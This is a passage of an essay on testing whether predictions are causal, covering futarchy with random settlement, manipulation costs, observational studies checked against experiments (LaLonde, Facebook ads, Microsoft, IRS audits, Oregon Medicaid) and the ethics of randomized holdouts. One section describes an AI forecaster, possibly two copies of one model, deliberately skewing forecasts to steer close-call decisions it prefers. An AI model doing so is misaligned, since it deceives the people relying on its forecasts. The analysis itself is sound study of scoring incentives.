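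Critics also object that a market can create a confounder by itself. Suppose a country is considering an expensive monument. The economy is equally likely to be strong or weak. National welfare would be 100 in a strong economy and 50 in a weak one, and the monument would reduce it by 2 either way. If traders believe that 70% of approvals would come in a strong economy and 70% of rejections in a weak one, they value welfare at 83 with approval and 65 with rejection. A country that follows the market would then approve the monument, even though it makes the country worse off.

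The objection assumes a correlation between approval and the economy, and Hanson's precautions would remove much of it. If the final prices already reflected everything traders knew about the economy, traders would learn nothing new about it from approval. But when approval looks certain, bets on rejection will almost certainly be refunded, so traders have little reason to correct the price of those bets. They could keep believing that rejection would signal a weak economy, and no outcome would prove them wrong. How often real traders would form such beliefs is an empirical question.

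### Which bets the draw should settle

Both sides agree that random decisions can make prices causal, but it matters which bets count. The monument example shows the difference this makes. Its prices are the traders' estimates of welfare, and the true effect is −2.

| Which bets count | If approved | If rejected | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, with no random decisions | 83 | 65 | +18 |
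| All, with 5% of decisions made by coin toss | 82.5 | 65.5 | +17 |
| All, with 5% of approvals reversed at random | 83 | 66 | +17 |
| Bets on approval, and bets on rejection only after a random reversal | 83 | 85 | −2 |
| Only those on decisions made by coin toss | 73 | 75 | −2 |

In the second row, the organizer lets people trade as usual and then makes a few decisions at random. This changes the prices very little, for the same reason that adding a small holdout to the clinic's records barely changed the drug's apparent effect.

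Hanson prefers to randomize only rejections. He suggests that a futarchy randomly reject 5% of the changes it would otherwise accept, because randomly keeping the old policy does less harm than randomly adopting a bad new one. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a change. A reader of his post asked whether the bets would have to be conditional on the random rejection, and the third and fourth rows show why this matters. If half of all proposals would fail anyway, fewer than 5% of rejections are random, so they have little influence on the price. Hanson's version works better for proposals that are almost certain to be approved, because when 99% of them would otherwise pass, about five in six rejections are random.

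The fourth row is a one-sided holdout, so it measures only the effect of the changes that the market would accept.

In the last row, bets count only if chance makes the decision. Hanson described a version in 2006 in which the organizer rolls two dice and, if both show one, flips a coin to choose the policy. Traders bet on what will happen in that case. Others have since proposed choosing at random only 0.1% of the time. In the other 99.9% of cases, the organizer refunds all bets and can use the prices freely, because nothing it does in those cases affects what the bets pay. The options can have different odds, such as a lower chance for a risky one, provided that the organizer sets the odds before trading begins.

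One exception is when people prepare for the decision they expect. A contractor who is behind in the market might lay off its staff, and then do badly if the draw gives it the job. The price would correctly forecast how the contractor does when it is chosen by surprise, but not how it would do if the city had planned to choose it. The method also works only for decisions that the organizer controls. Someone who fears a lawsuit from Apple can't use it to learn what would happen if Apple sued, unless Apple agrees to let a draw decide.

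### Tied-up money and manipulation

Traders have little reason to study a question if their bets will count only once in 1,000 times. Supporters of the 0.1% scheme would make the stakes 1,000 times larger to compensate, just as the theorem divides by the probability. An organizer who would normally spend $10,000 to attract traders would offer $10 million, and get it back unless the decision was made at random. The expected cost is still $10,000, and an insurer could cover the risk for slightly more. An organizer with 1,000 questions could instead announce that only one of them, chosen at random, will count, so that the same money could back bets on all of them.

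Critics argue that rare settlement also makes manipulation cheap. Suppose two firms want a city contract that is worth $1 million in profit to either, and the smaller firm would do the job better. In 1% of cases, a coin toss chooses the firm and the bets count. In the rest, the city refunds the bets and chooses the firm with the higher price 80% of the time. By buying enough bets on itself to keep its price higher, the larger firm gets the contract in 0.99 × 80% = 79.2% of cases. It loses money on its bets only if the coin chooses it, which happens in 0.5% of cases. Even if it then lost everything it had bet, it would break even at

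0.792 × $1 million / 0.005 ≈ $158 million

or about 160 times the contract's value.

That figure leaves out the larger firm's chance of winning without manipulation, which it has because the city ignores the prices 20% of the time. If we count only the increase in its chances, the firm breaks even at about $119 million. But a firm that pays 60 cents for a bet worth 40 loses only 20 cents on average, so it could afford to bet more than this calculation suggests. The exact multiple is uncertain, but the firm can clearly afford to bet far more than the contract is worth.

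In an ordinary market, other traders would profit by betting against the firm. Here, a trader could pay 40 cents for a bet against it that is worth 60 cents, but the bet counts only 0.5% of the time. The expected profit is 0.1 cents on 40 cents, or 0.25%. A savings account that pays 4% a year, the comparison the Manifold newsletter uses for ordinary conditional markets, would earn as much in 23 days. If the market lasts longer than that, the trader would earn more from the savings account than from correcting the price.

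A proposed solution is to let traders use, as collateral, claims that pay $1 only if the draw makes their bet count. A company could sell these claims at a fair price of half a cent each. To back a 40-cent bet, a trader would buy claims for 0.2 cents and expect 0.3 cents in return, a 50% profit and the same return as in a market where every bet counts. Billing traders after the draw would also avoid tying up their money, but some might not pay.

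This answers the objection about tied-up money, as long as traders trust whoever sells the claims. The larger firm still has a reason to manipulate the price, and it can buy cheap claims too. But every dollar it overpays becomes expected profit for someone else, so it would have to outbid everyone willing to bet against it. That protects the city if enough informed traders take part, which is uncertain for a small contract. The critics go too far in claiming that no payout can both reveal causal effects and let people act on them. They are right that people who gain from the decision itself will have a reason to distort the price, but traders who care only about their bets will not.

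Even the possibility of manipulation can make a market less useful. In a laboratory experiment, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan found that managers made too little use of the information in prices when some traders were trying to manipulate the market. When nobody was manipulating the market, suspicion of manipulation had a similar effect and led to worse decisions.

### An AI has no money to tie up

Many of these objections don't apply when the forecaster is an AI and its developer assigns the score. The AI needs no collateral, gives up no interest while it waits, and doesn't have to find someone to bet against. The developer can multiply a score by 1,000 without needing 1,000 times as much money. Scoring the AI only on randomized cases gives it no reason to steer the decision, as long as the odds of the random draw are fixed in advance and the draw comes after the forecast.

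Giving each randomized case more weight doesn't fix the shortage of data, because it adds no information. In the drug example, detecting a 3-point error in a model's prediction took about 7,440 randomized patients. If only 0.1% of decisions were randomized, collecting that many cases would take more than 7 million decisions. A developer therefore has a reason to randomize more often than a betting market would, wherever the actions are safe enough. Bad actions would still cause harm, and people would still need to follow the random draw.

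The objection about manipulation applies here only if the AI cares which action people take, as the larger firm does. Such an AI might accept a lower score in the few randomized cases to influence all the others. Weighting matters here because the penalty for lying would otherwise be only as frequent as the randomized cases. With the weights and the Brier score, lowering one forecast by d worsens the AI's score by d² on average. Reversing a choice between products with 50% and 25% chances of success would carry a penalty of just over 0.0625, but if the chances were 50% and 48%, the penalty would be only about 0.0004. An AI with even a slight preference could therefore decide most close calls. The company would lose little on each one, but the losses could add up if the AI always favored the same side.

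Boutilier's remedy, reducing the forecaster's reward when its preferred action is taken, is difficult to apply here because developers may not know what the AI prefers. Competition between two AIs removes any gain in score from steering the decision, but two copies of the same model may prefer the same action and both skew their forecasts in its favor. Each could still improve its score by correcting the other, so this would happen only if they valued the action more than the points they gave up.

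## What policy and industry experiments have shown

A forecaster with no reason to lie can still mislead people if it learned from misleading records. Researchers have measured the size of these errors by comparing estimates from ordinary records with the results of assigning the same action at random. Some government agencies also randomize a small share of their decisions every year, which gives some idea of what a permanent holdout costs and what people can learn from it.

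### Campbell's case for experiments

After 324 people died on Connecticut's roads in 1955, the governor cracked down on speeding. Deaths fell to 284 the next year, and he credited the crackdown. In a 1969 essay, *Reforms as Experiments*, the psychologist Donald Campbell pointed out that the governor had acted because 1955 was an unusually bad year, and deaths tend to fall after such a year whatever anyone does. The fall was therefore weak evidence that the crackdown worked.

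Campbell wanted governments to try out new programs as experiments, then keep, change or drop them depending on the results. He thought officials often avoid this because they have promised that a program will work and can't risk finding out that it doesn't. He advised them to commit publicly to solving the problem instead of to one solution. When a program has too few places for everyone who qualifies, he recommended a lottery, because comparing winners with losers would show the program's effect.

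A company that has promised customers good advice from its AI is in a similar position to Campbell's officials, since a holdout might show that the advice is wrong.

### Job training

In the 1970s, a US program called National Supported Work offered up to 12 months of training to people with very poor job prospects, such as former prisoners and people who had not finished high school. A random draw kept about half of the 6,600 people in its evaluation out of the program. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) describes how the economist Robert LaLonde used this draw in 1986 to test the statistical methods of the time.

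The experiment showed that training raised yearly earnings by about $886 for men and $851 for women. LaLonde then replaced the randomized control group with people from two national surveys, as a researcher without an experiment might have done. The groups were very different. Men in the experiment had earned about $3,000 in 1975, while men in the surveys had earned $14,000 or $19,000, depending on the survey.

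LaLonde tried seven ways of adjusting for such differences, using six comparison groups drawn from the surveys. Many of the results suggested that training greatly reduced earnings. The results also varied widely between methods, and how well each method fitted the data was little help in choosing one. He concluded that studies without random assignment might contain "large and unknown biases".

In 1999, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached a much more hopeful conclusion from part of the same data. They used only the men whose 1974 earnings were known, for whom the experimental benchmark was $1,794, and compared trainees with similar men from the surveys. Their estimates came close to the benchmark.

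Imbens and Xu repeated the analysis with ten methods, including several that use machine learning. Without any adjustment, the trainees earned $8,497 less than the men in the larger survey. After adjustment, every method gave a positive estimate of training's effect on earnings, and several estimates were close to the experiment's $1,794. When Imbens and Xu removed people who had no close counterpart in the other group, the estimates were even closer to one another and to the experiment's.

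This success did not extend to the other survey. After the same trimming, the experimental benchmark for the remaining men was a gain of $306, but every method estimated that training had reduced their earnings. These estimates were too imprecise to establish that they disagreed with the experiment. With LaLonde's original group of men, whose 1974 earnings are unknown, most modern estimates were also negative and did not match the experiment.

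Imbens and Xu also ran a placebo test by estimating the training's effect on earnings in 1975, before the training took place. The experiment correctly gave a result close to zero, but every method that used the surveys produced a large negative "effect". The test could not adjust for 1975 earnings, as the main estimates did, so failing it does not prove that those estimates were wrong. But it gives a researcher without an experiment little reason to trust them. Imbens and Xu think the close match in the larger survey may have given researchers false confidence.

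Estimates for individual trainees were less reliable than the average. In the experiment, the estimated effects for different kinds of men ranged from a loss of $236 to a gain of $3,817. Estimates from the larger survey ranged from a loss of $5,667 to a gain of $7,102 and suggested that training harmed over a quarter of the trainees, even though their average was about right. Trimming narrowed the range, but it remained much too wide. An AI that predicts what will happen in a particular case also has to make individual estimates, which is harder than estimating an average.

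### Advertising on Facebook

Training programs have a few thousand participants and short records. Facebook has detailed records on billions of people, so advertising is a good place to check whether more data could solve the problem.

In a Facebook experiment, a random draw decides who can't see a company's advertisement. When the advertisement would have appeared to one of these people, Facebook shows them the runner-up in the auction for that space instead. Comparing this group with the people who could see the advertisement gives the effect of the campaign.

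Most advertisers don't run such experiments. They compare people who saw the advertisement with similar people who didn't. This is risky because people who spend more time online see more advertisements and buy more online, and because Facebook's software shows advertisements to the people it predicts will buy.

*A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) tested several matching and regression methods on 15 experiments with 500 million observations. In half of the experiments, every method's estimate of the percentage increase in purchases was off by a factor of three. The researchers also calculated that, in some campaigns, correcting the estimates would take missing information that explained more than everything they had on record.

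Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, repeated the comparison with 663 experiments and more than 5,000 facts about each user, including Facebook's own estimate of how likely the user was to buy. One method matched people who had similar chances of seeing the advertisement. The other was a doubly robust estimator, with neural networks predicting both who would see the advertisement and who would buy. These are the median increases among people who saw the advertisement:

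| Outcome | Experiment | Doubly robust | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Errors of this size can reverse a decision. Suppose people who saw a $30,000 campaign made 10,500 purchases, each worth $20 in profit. If the campaign raised purchases by 5%, it caused 500 of them and lost $20,000. An advertiser who believed the increase was 24% would credit the campaign with about 2,030 purchases and think it had made more than $10,000.

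In about four-fifths of the comparisons, adjusting for the records gave an estimate closer to the experimental result than the raw difference between people who saw the advertisement and people who didn't. But the doubly robust estimate still differed significantly from the experimental result three-quarters of the time. Both methods were more accurate for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had already dealt with the company, though the errors remained large.

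Gordon and his co-authors believe the problem lies in the data, not the models. An auction determines whether someone sees an advertisement, and its outcome depends on the rival bids and on what Facebook's software predicts about the user at that moment. Facebook doesn't normally keep these details, because storing them for billions of auctions would be expensive. The Facebook studies show that a company can lack a complete log of what influenced a decision even when its own software makes the decision.

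### When records came close to the experiment

Gordon and his co-authors also describe a success, a 2021 paper by Tunuguntla in which the estimated effect was close to the result of an experiment. Tunuguntla built the bidding system, so he had a record of each bid and the information behind it. He treated the bid as the action, instead of whether the person saw the advertisement. His software chose the bids, while seeing the advertisement also depended on competitors and on whether the person scrolled far enough. This is one paper, and most advertising platforms don't keep the records the method needs.

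In December 2022, Microsoft switched on a new Windows feature for a random 2.6% of the devices in an experiment. In a similar group of devices outside the experiment, 4.5% of owners had switched it on themselves. In *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, Young and Dillon (2026) tried to recover the experimental results from the second group. They had the same information on both groups, including device type and how much each owner used the device.

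Young and Dillon measured two outcomes, which the paper does not identify because the data are public. One was a general measure of device performance. People who used their devices more were more likely to switch on the feature, and heavy use also affected performance, so the raw comparison was wrong. After Young and Dillon adjusted for the records, all five methods gave results consistent with the experiment.

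The other outcome was the one the feature was designed to change. In the experiment, the feature reduced the chance of this outcome by 43%, but the estimate from the adjusted records was 54%, hardly better than the raw comparison. The devices, feature and methods were the same as before. Young and Dillon suspect that the company's standard list of facts about devices and users covers what matters for general performance but misses something specific to this outcome. In the trimmed data, their model could barely predict the outcome among devices with the feature.

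Success on the first outcome also depended on careful analysis. Young and Dillon removed 32% of the devices because there were too few similar devices whose users had made the other choice. They also tuned their machine-learning models on held-out data and averaged many runs. With badly tuned models, the estimate was no better than the raw difference. Any analyst can do this tuning without an experiment, but tuning can't make up for a missing variable.

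Sensitivity analysis, a common check, gave the wrong impression of which estimate to trust. It measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to reduce an estimated effect to zero. For the general outcome, a confounder explaining 1.3% of the remaining variation in both the outcome and the choice to use the feature would have been enough, under the researchers' assumptions. For the outcome the feature targeted, it would have had to explain about 75%. Yet the estimate for the general outcome was right, while the estimate for the targeted outcome was 11 points too high. The feature did have a large effect on the targeted outcome, so no plausible confounder could have produced the whole estimate, but one could still have inflated it.

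The records were better at ranking groups of devices by effect. In the experiment, the feature lowered the chance of the targeted outcome by 46 percentage points in the group with the largest effect and by 23 points in the group with the smallest. The estimates from the adjusted records were 56 and 41 points, and they put the groups in the right order. If Microsoft could give the feature to only some devices, it could use the records to choose the right ones. But if the feature were worth using only where it lowered the chance by at least 30 points, relying on the records would lead Microsoft to wrongly include the group with the smallest effect.

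The successful studies all had good information about why people ended up with one action or the other. Shadish and colleagues, for example, had asked students how much they liked mathematics before some of them chose between the two courses. Imbens and Xu give another example, a study of Massachusetts lottery players with six years of earnings data from before each win. It passed their placebo tests, although there was no experiment to check its result against. The number of variables seems to matter less, since Facebook had thousands and still lacked the important ones.

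### Random tax audits

Unlike the one-time studies described so far, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has randomized some of its audits for decades. Most of its audits target returns that look suspicious, so they can't show how much tax goes unpaid on returns that look normal.

Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 tax returns, and audits find errors in 60 of them. Those audits don't show how many of the other 900 contain errors. If the IRS also audits a random 50 of the 900 and finds errors in 10, it can estimate that about 180 of the 900 contain errors, three times as many as were found among the flagged returns. In the terms used earlier, the action is an audit and the outcome is the tax it recovers. The problem is simpler than in the drug example because one of the two potential outcomes is known, since the IRS recovers nothing without an audit.

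The IRS uses random audits to estimate total unpaid tax and to update the formulas that select other returns for audit. It stopped measuring compliance this way after the 1988 tax year. By 2002, it was concerned that it had become worse at targeting audits, according to *Tax Administration* (2002), a report by the US Government Accountability Office. Outdated formulas also led to more audits of people who had done nothing wrong.

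The IRS then began the National Research Program, which has shrunk considerably since. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) gives these approximate sample sizes:

| Tax year | Returns in the program |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 45,000 |
| 2006–2015 | 12,500–14,200 a year |
| 2016–2018 | 3,400–4,000 a year |
| 2019 | 8,000, half chosen by a new method that uses AI |
| 2020 | 1,500 |
| 2021 | 4,000, of which 1,500 represent all taxpayers |

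The new method uses AI models to score each return, then draws two samples. The first gives every return some chance of being selected. The second focuses on returns where the models predict that an audit would change the tax bill substantially, so it can't represent all taxpayers by itself.

The program is a small share of all audits. Money reports that the IRS was auditing over a million returns a year as recently as 2017, and opened 335,000 audits in fiscal year 2024 and 205,000 in 2025. Research audits were probably a little over 1% of the total before the cuts, though the figures don't cover exactly the same years. The representative sample for 2021 had 1,500 returns, which is less than 0.5% of the number of audits opened in 2024.

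The IRS used random audits and other data to estimate that people and businesses failed to pay $496 billion a year on time in 2014–2016, about 15% of what they owed. It also found that people report income much more accurately when someone else, such as an employer, reports it too. Sole proprietors, whose income often isn't reported by anyone else, account for one of the largest parts of this shortfall.

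Selecting tax returns at random did not ensure that auditors measured unpaid tax accurately, so a model could match the audit results perfectly and still be wrong about who owes tax. The auditors found $145 billion a year in tax that individuals owed on underreported income. The IRS raised this to $278 billion to allow for what it thinks auditors missed, and GAO criticized it for not studying why they missed it. In a trial on returns reporting more than $30 million in income, specialists in wealthy taxpayers generally identified different potential problems from those identified by the program's usual auditors.

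In research audits, the IRS also goes through a return almost line by line, while in ordinary audits it usually looks at a few issues. Comparing the two directly would mix the effect of how the IRS chose a return with the effect of how thoroughly it examined it.

### Combining random and targeted audits

Targeted audits bring in more money than random ones, so each random audit gives up some revenue. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues worked with the IRS to measure this loss in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022). They used the results of random audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate an agency that could audit 600 returns a year. After each year's results, the agency updated its model and estimated the average underpayment among all taxpayers.

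| How the agency chose returns | Tax recovered | Average error (bias) | Spread of the estimates | Audits that found under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| The same, but 10% at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Random, with higher odds for higher predictions | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Entirely at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

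Choosing 10% of audits at random reduced the bias by more than half. It also lowered revenue by about 5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The loss was small because the other 90% of audits were still targeted.

The third row is the researchers' own method. It groups returns with similar predictions, gives groups with higher predictions better odds of an audit, and picks at random within each group. Because the agency knows the odds for every return, it can use inverse propensity weighting to remove the bias, but this makes the estimate noisier. A typical estimate would be off by about 25%, counting both bias and spread, compared with about 10% in the second row, where a model filled in the returns that nobody audited.

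Henderson and colleagues still prefer the unbiased method for public agencies, and US budget rules have at times required unbiased estimates. Their preference is reasonable, because noise averages out over several years but bias may not, and an agency that audits only suspicious returns cannot tell how large its bias is. An organization that mainly wants a good estimate this year might choose the method in the second row.

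The purely targeted agency recovered the most money, so the simulation does not show that random audits improve targeting. But that agency started with two years of random audits and chose from a pool the IRS had drawn at random. An agency that had never randomized could do much worse.

More than half of the random audits found almost nothing, so part of the burden falls on people who had paid what they owed. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), an independent office within the IRS, has proposed compensating people whose random audits lead to no change in their taxes. The next section covers whether it is fair to choose people for audits at random.

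The program's history suggests that a standing holdout is easy to cut, because the revenue lost to random audits is visible immediately while the formulas get worse slowly. The program used to include more than 2,500 returns a year that claimed a tax credit for low-income workers, and now includes fewer than 500. IRS officials told GAO that the smaller samples will make the estimate of unpaid tax less certain. GAO reported in 2026 that the research group responsible for the estimates had lost 63 employees.

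### Customs inspections and insurance claims

Customs agencies have the same difficulty with travelers and cargo. In addition to targeted searches, US customs officers have searched a random sample of the vehicles and air passengers they would otherwise have let through, to estimate how many violations they miss.

Random or exploratory inspections can also keep a model up to date. In *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, Kim, Mai and colleagues simulated inspections using several years of import records from three African countries. Inspecting only the most suspicious goods brought in more revenue at first, but a mix that also included goods the model was unsure about eventually did better because trade patterns changed. Inspecting uncertain cases helps improve a model, but estimating how much fraud gets through overall requires every shipment to have a known chance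 of inspection.

*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) explains that insurers who investigate only suspicious claims can get a false picture of what fraud looks like. The paper proposes choosing claims to investigate at random, in proportion to their predicted chance of fraud. A claim with a 20% predicted chance would then be half as likely to be investigated as one with a 40% chance, instead of being ruled out. The paper notes that comparing such strategies on real data would be difficult, because it would require claims that an insurer had investigated at random.

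### Oregon's health insurance lottery

In 2008, Oregon had enough money to add about 10,000 low-income adults to Medicaid, the public health insurance program, but about 90,000 people signed up. The state held a lottery, as Campbell had recommended for programs with too few places. It drew about 30,000 names, since many winners would not qualify or would never complete the application.

Amy Finkelstein, Katherine Baicker and their colleagues compared lottery winners with losers. Over 18 months, winners averaged about 0.1 more emergency department visits. Winning raised the chance of having Medicaid by only about 25 percentage points, so the researchers divided this difference by 0.25, as in the earlier example where a computer recommended the drug. Medicaid therefore increased visits by about 0.4 per person, or 40%, among people who got it because they won.

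In this case, insurance increased emergency visits. Many people had expected it to reduce them, because insured patients can more easily see a regular doctor before a problem becomes an emergency. A forecaster could have relied on that sensible argument and predicted the wrong direction of the effect.

Medicaid reduced medical debt and nearly eliminated very large medical bills. After about two years, it had lowered the rate of depression by about 9 percentage points. It had no statistically significant effect on blood pressure, cholesterol or blood sugar, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out worthwhile improvements.

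Oregon's single lottery draw let researchers measure dozens of outcomes, including some they added later. A large lottery is therefore a good test of an AI, which could record predictions for all the outcomes before the results come in. But one lottery can't show whether the predictions stay accurate as medical care changes, whereas the IRS program can show this for audits as conditions change. Whether Oregon's results apply to other states is a separate question.

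### Applying this to an AI's predictions

Most of these studies tested methods for analyzing records, whereas a holdout tests an AI's predictions directly, so it works even if nobody knows how the AI produced them. The studies still give some idea of what to expect. An AI trained on a company's own data has the same information as the analysts in these studies, or less, and will usually make the same errors. A language model may do better if it was trained on reports of similar experiments, as the study by Vivalt suggests, but that training also makes famous experiments such as LaLonde's poor tests of the model.

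The Microsoft study shows the risk of testing only the outcome that is easiest to measure. A company that checked only general performance would have concluded that its records were good enough, then overestimated the effect it cared about most. Each outcome that influences a decision needs its own test, even if the action and the people are the same.

*Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies* (2025) describes methods that automatically search for groups of patients for whom records and a randomized trial give different results. An organization could use these methods to decide for which groups it can rely on an AI's predictions and for which it should keep randomizing. Searching through many groups will turn up some differences by chance, so the organization should check them against a new set of randomized cases.

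Small effects are hard to detect in a single experiment, even a large one. The typical Facebook experiment involved 7.3 million people, yet a quarter of the experiments had less than an even chance of detecting a 10% increase, and the typical increase in purchases was only 5%. Few organizations could test a single prediction that precisely. But errors too small to detect in one experiment can become obvious across hundreds, as the consistent overestimates at Facebook did. An AI that advises on hundreds of small decisions could be tested the same way, by randomizing a few cases of each decision and checking whether its predicted effects are too large on average. This would show whether the AI tends to exaggerate, but not which of its predictions were wrong.

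## The ethics of deciding by lot

The strongest objection to a randomized holdout is that it can require a doctor to treat a patient in a way the doctor believes is worse, so that later patients can get better advice. In the drug example, if a severely ill patient enters the holdout and is assigned no drug by coin flip, the risk of relapse rises from 40% to 60%. Making the holdout smaller does not answer this objection, because the harm to each patient who loses the drug stays the same.

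Policy trials have faced the same objection. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* lists six problems with randomized trials of development programs that Stéphane Baele identified in 2013. One is that a draw treats equal people unequally. Another, which Baele took from Kant, is that people who have not consented become a means to someone else's end.

Withholding a prediction is milder than assigning a treatment, since the doctor still chooses the treatment that seems best. But Chislett and colleagues point out that a doctor who could use an accurate risk score has a duty to consider it, so withholding one also needs a justification.

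### When nobody knows which action is better

Equipoise is uncertainty among experts about which of two options is better. If it holds, nobody knowingly gives a patient the worse option, so the objection to deciding by lot fails. According to *Characteristics of clinical trials associated with appeal and return on investment*, randomizing patients is ethical only where equipoise can reasonably be said to apply.

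If an AI's prediction is the only reason to prefer one action, equipoise remains, however precise the prediction is. The clinic's model predicts a 37% risk of relapse with the drug and 24% without it, which can make assigning the drug by coin toss look harmful. These figures describe what usually happens to patients who do or don't get the drug, and the holdout is meant to test whether the drug causes the difference.

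Often the model's prediction is not the only reason to expect a treatment to help. The clinic's doctors have seen severely ill patients do better on the drug, and doubts about the model don't weaken that evidence. Predictions from records also tend to be partly right. At Facebook, they exaggerated the effects of advertisements but usually got the direction right. Suppose a doctor thinks there is an 80% chance that a treatment lowers a patient's risk by 10 points and a 20% chance that it raises it by 10. A doctor who withholds the treatment then knowingly raises the patient's expected risk by 6 points, despite being uncertain whether it helps.

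Equipoise also ends when the test succeeds. Chislett and colleagues explain why it can't justify a permanent holdout for a risk score. If the score has been shown to help patients, there is no equipoise about withholding it, and if it doesn't help, there is no reason to use it. Equipoise could apply only when the score is new.

A related reply is that using an untested method is also an experiment, but on everyone and with no comparison group. *Terracotta* argues that students risk inferior teaching whenever a teacher tries something new, just as they do in an experiment. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the education company Pearson, which was criticized for randomly showing encouraging messages to students at some schools and not others. The students who saw no messages attempted more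 problems. If Pearson had followed its instincts and shown the messages to everyone, it might have made its software worse without drawing any complaints.

This is a good argument against adopting an AI's advice without a test, but it is weaker when an organization could ignore the AI. If the clinic follows its model, 400 of every 1,000 patients relapse, compared with 305 if its doctors decide.

### When there is not enough for everyone

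Most of the people who entered Oregon's Medicaid lottery would have gone without insurance however the state allocated places, and the draw did not reduce the number of places. A queue would have favored people who heard about the program early, and letting officials choose would have risked favoritism. When people have equal claims to a place, giving each an equal chance is at least as fair as any other rule.

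Patients do not always have equal claims to a treatment. Suppose the clinic has enough of the drug for half its patients. If it could give the drug to all the severely ill patients, 30% of its patients would relapse, compared with 32.5% under a lottery. The clinic can avoid some of these extra relapses by giving sicker patients better odds, as long as it records the odds.

The shortage also has to be real. An organization can't create one by withholding something it could give to everybody, and showing a computer's prediction to one more doctor takes almost no extra resources. Scarcity is a better reason to decide by lot when the AI recommends something limited, such as a hospital bed or a caseworker's time.

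Tax audits are harder to defend this way because a random audit distributes a burden. The IRS can't audit everyone, but it could audit only returns that look suspicious, and someone chosen at random has given it no reason for an audit. The best defense, as with jury service, is that everyone benefits from the system and runs the same small risk of having to help maintain it. A random audit also carries no accusation, whereas a targeted one may rest on an outdated formula. But research audits are more thorough than ordinary ones, so they create more work for innocent people chosen for them. Paying those people for that work, as the Taxpayer Advocate Service has proposed, would make the system much fairer.

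### When leaving out the test harms more people

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that a holdout looks ethically doubtful, but argue that it is often unethical not to use one. A holdout confines the harm to the people in it, while the alternatives give the whole population inaccurate predictions. In their pre-eclampsia example, the held-out women would have a few dozen extra cases at most, while the updated score would prevent hundreds.

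A net benefit across all patients does not by itself justify harming the people who were held out. A stronger version of the argument is based on each person's prospects before the draw. If holdouts continue for many years, each patient has a small chance of going without a score and a large chance of using one that earlier holdouts made accurate. Most people would have reason to accept that arrangement. The first patients have less reason, because they take the risk without benefiting from earlier holdouts.

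The argument also requires that no safer method would work as well. This may not be true for a chatbot that already chooses its replies at random, since its operator may be able to learn the same thing from existing logs.

Chislett and colleagues also point out that the case for a holdout tends to be strongest where the objection to it is strongest, because the more dangerous it is to go without a score, the more dangerous it generally is to have an inaccurate one. Comparing totals can't settle whether to run the holdout.

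Chislett and colleagues use two real models to show when they would accept a holdout. SPARRA estimates the risk that a patient in Scotland will need emergency admission to hospital within a year. Family doctors see the score alongside a lot of other information, and any harm from withholding it would probably be small and slow to appear, so a holdout might be acceptable. The Epic Sepsis Model updates its estimate of a hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and treatment within that time may save the patient's life. Chislett and colleagues consider a holdout there a gross violation of research ethics even if patients consent, and patients that ill are in no position to consent.

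### Choosing whom to hold out

Chislett and colleagues compare three ways of choosing patients who will go without a score:

| | Random individuals | Random hospitals or areas | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Benefit** | Best data for updating the score | Good data if the places chosen are typical | Less accurate score for everyone |
| **Harm** | Falls on people who did not agree to it | Falls on everyone in the places chosen | Falls on people who agreed, but consent does not excuse serious harm |
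| **Autonomy** | Patients can't choose whether doctors see a score | The same, for whole communities | Greatest, if patients can withdraw |
| **Justice** | No group is systematically over-represented | Care depends on where people live | Some groups volunteer more and bear more of the risk |
| **Consent** | Not sought | Not sought | Sought |

In all three designs, patients can still get any treatment they and their doctor agree on. Randomizing whole hospitals lets a doctor treat all patients the same way. But in the first two designs, patients who don't know about the holdout may reasonably assume that their doctor has seen a score, and letting them believe this when it isn't true conflicts with the doctor's duty to be truthful.

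Asking for volunteers biases the data because people who agree differ from people who refuse. Suppose a group of patients have identical records, but half have a 40% risk of a heart attack or stroke and half have a 16% risk, for reasons that nobody recorded. The average is 28%. If 10% of the high-risk patients and 30% of the low-risk ones volunteer, the rate among volunteers is

(0.10 × 40% + 0.30 × 16%) / (0.10 + 0.30) = 22%

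A score fitted to the volunteers would assign everyone in the group a 22% risk. If doctors prescribe statins above 25%, they would treat too few of these patients. Balancing the volunteers by age or sex would not help, because the records are already identical.

This is a serious problem for updating a score, but less so for testing whether predictions are causal. An organization can ask for consent first and then randomize only the people who agree. The comparison is then valid for them, though its result may not apply to people who refused. Consent has to come before the draw because if people learn their assignment before they decide, those who dislike it can leave, and the groups are no longer comparable.

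### Do people object to being randomized?

Chislett and colleagues warn that holding patients out without consent could damage trust in the health system. Researchers disagree about how much people mind. Across 16 studies with 5,873 participants, Meyer and colleagues found that people often object to an experiment comparing two policies even when they would accept either policy for everyone.

In the first study, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist. Some participants read that the director printed it on every doctor's badge, some that the director put it on posters, and some that the director randomly assigned patients to one or the other. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the appropriateness of the badges 3.93, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74. The experiment scored 0.94 standard deviations (SD) below the badges and 1.32 SD below the posters, which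 are very large differences. The gap averaged 0.44 SD in six areas outside ordinary medical care, such as retirement plans and self-driving cars, and was close to zero for basic income. Health care workers disliked the experiments about as much as the public did.

Participants were inconsistent about consent. In the four studies whose comments the researchers analyzed, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected, while fewer than 1% made this complaint about a policy imposed on everyone. Some also assumed that experts already knew which option was better, a belief that a confident AI prediction could encourage.

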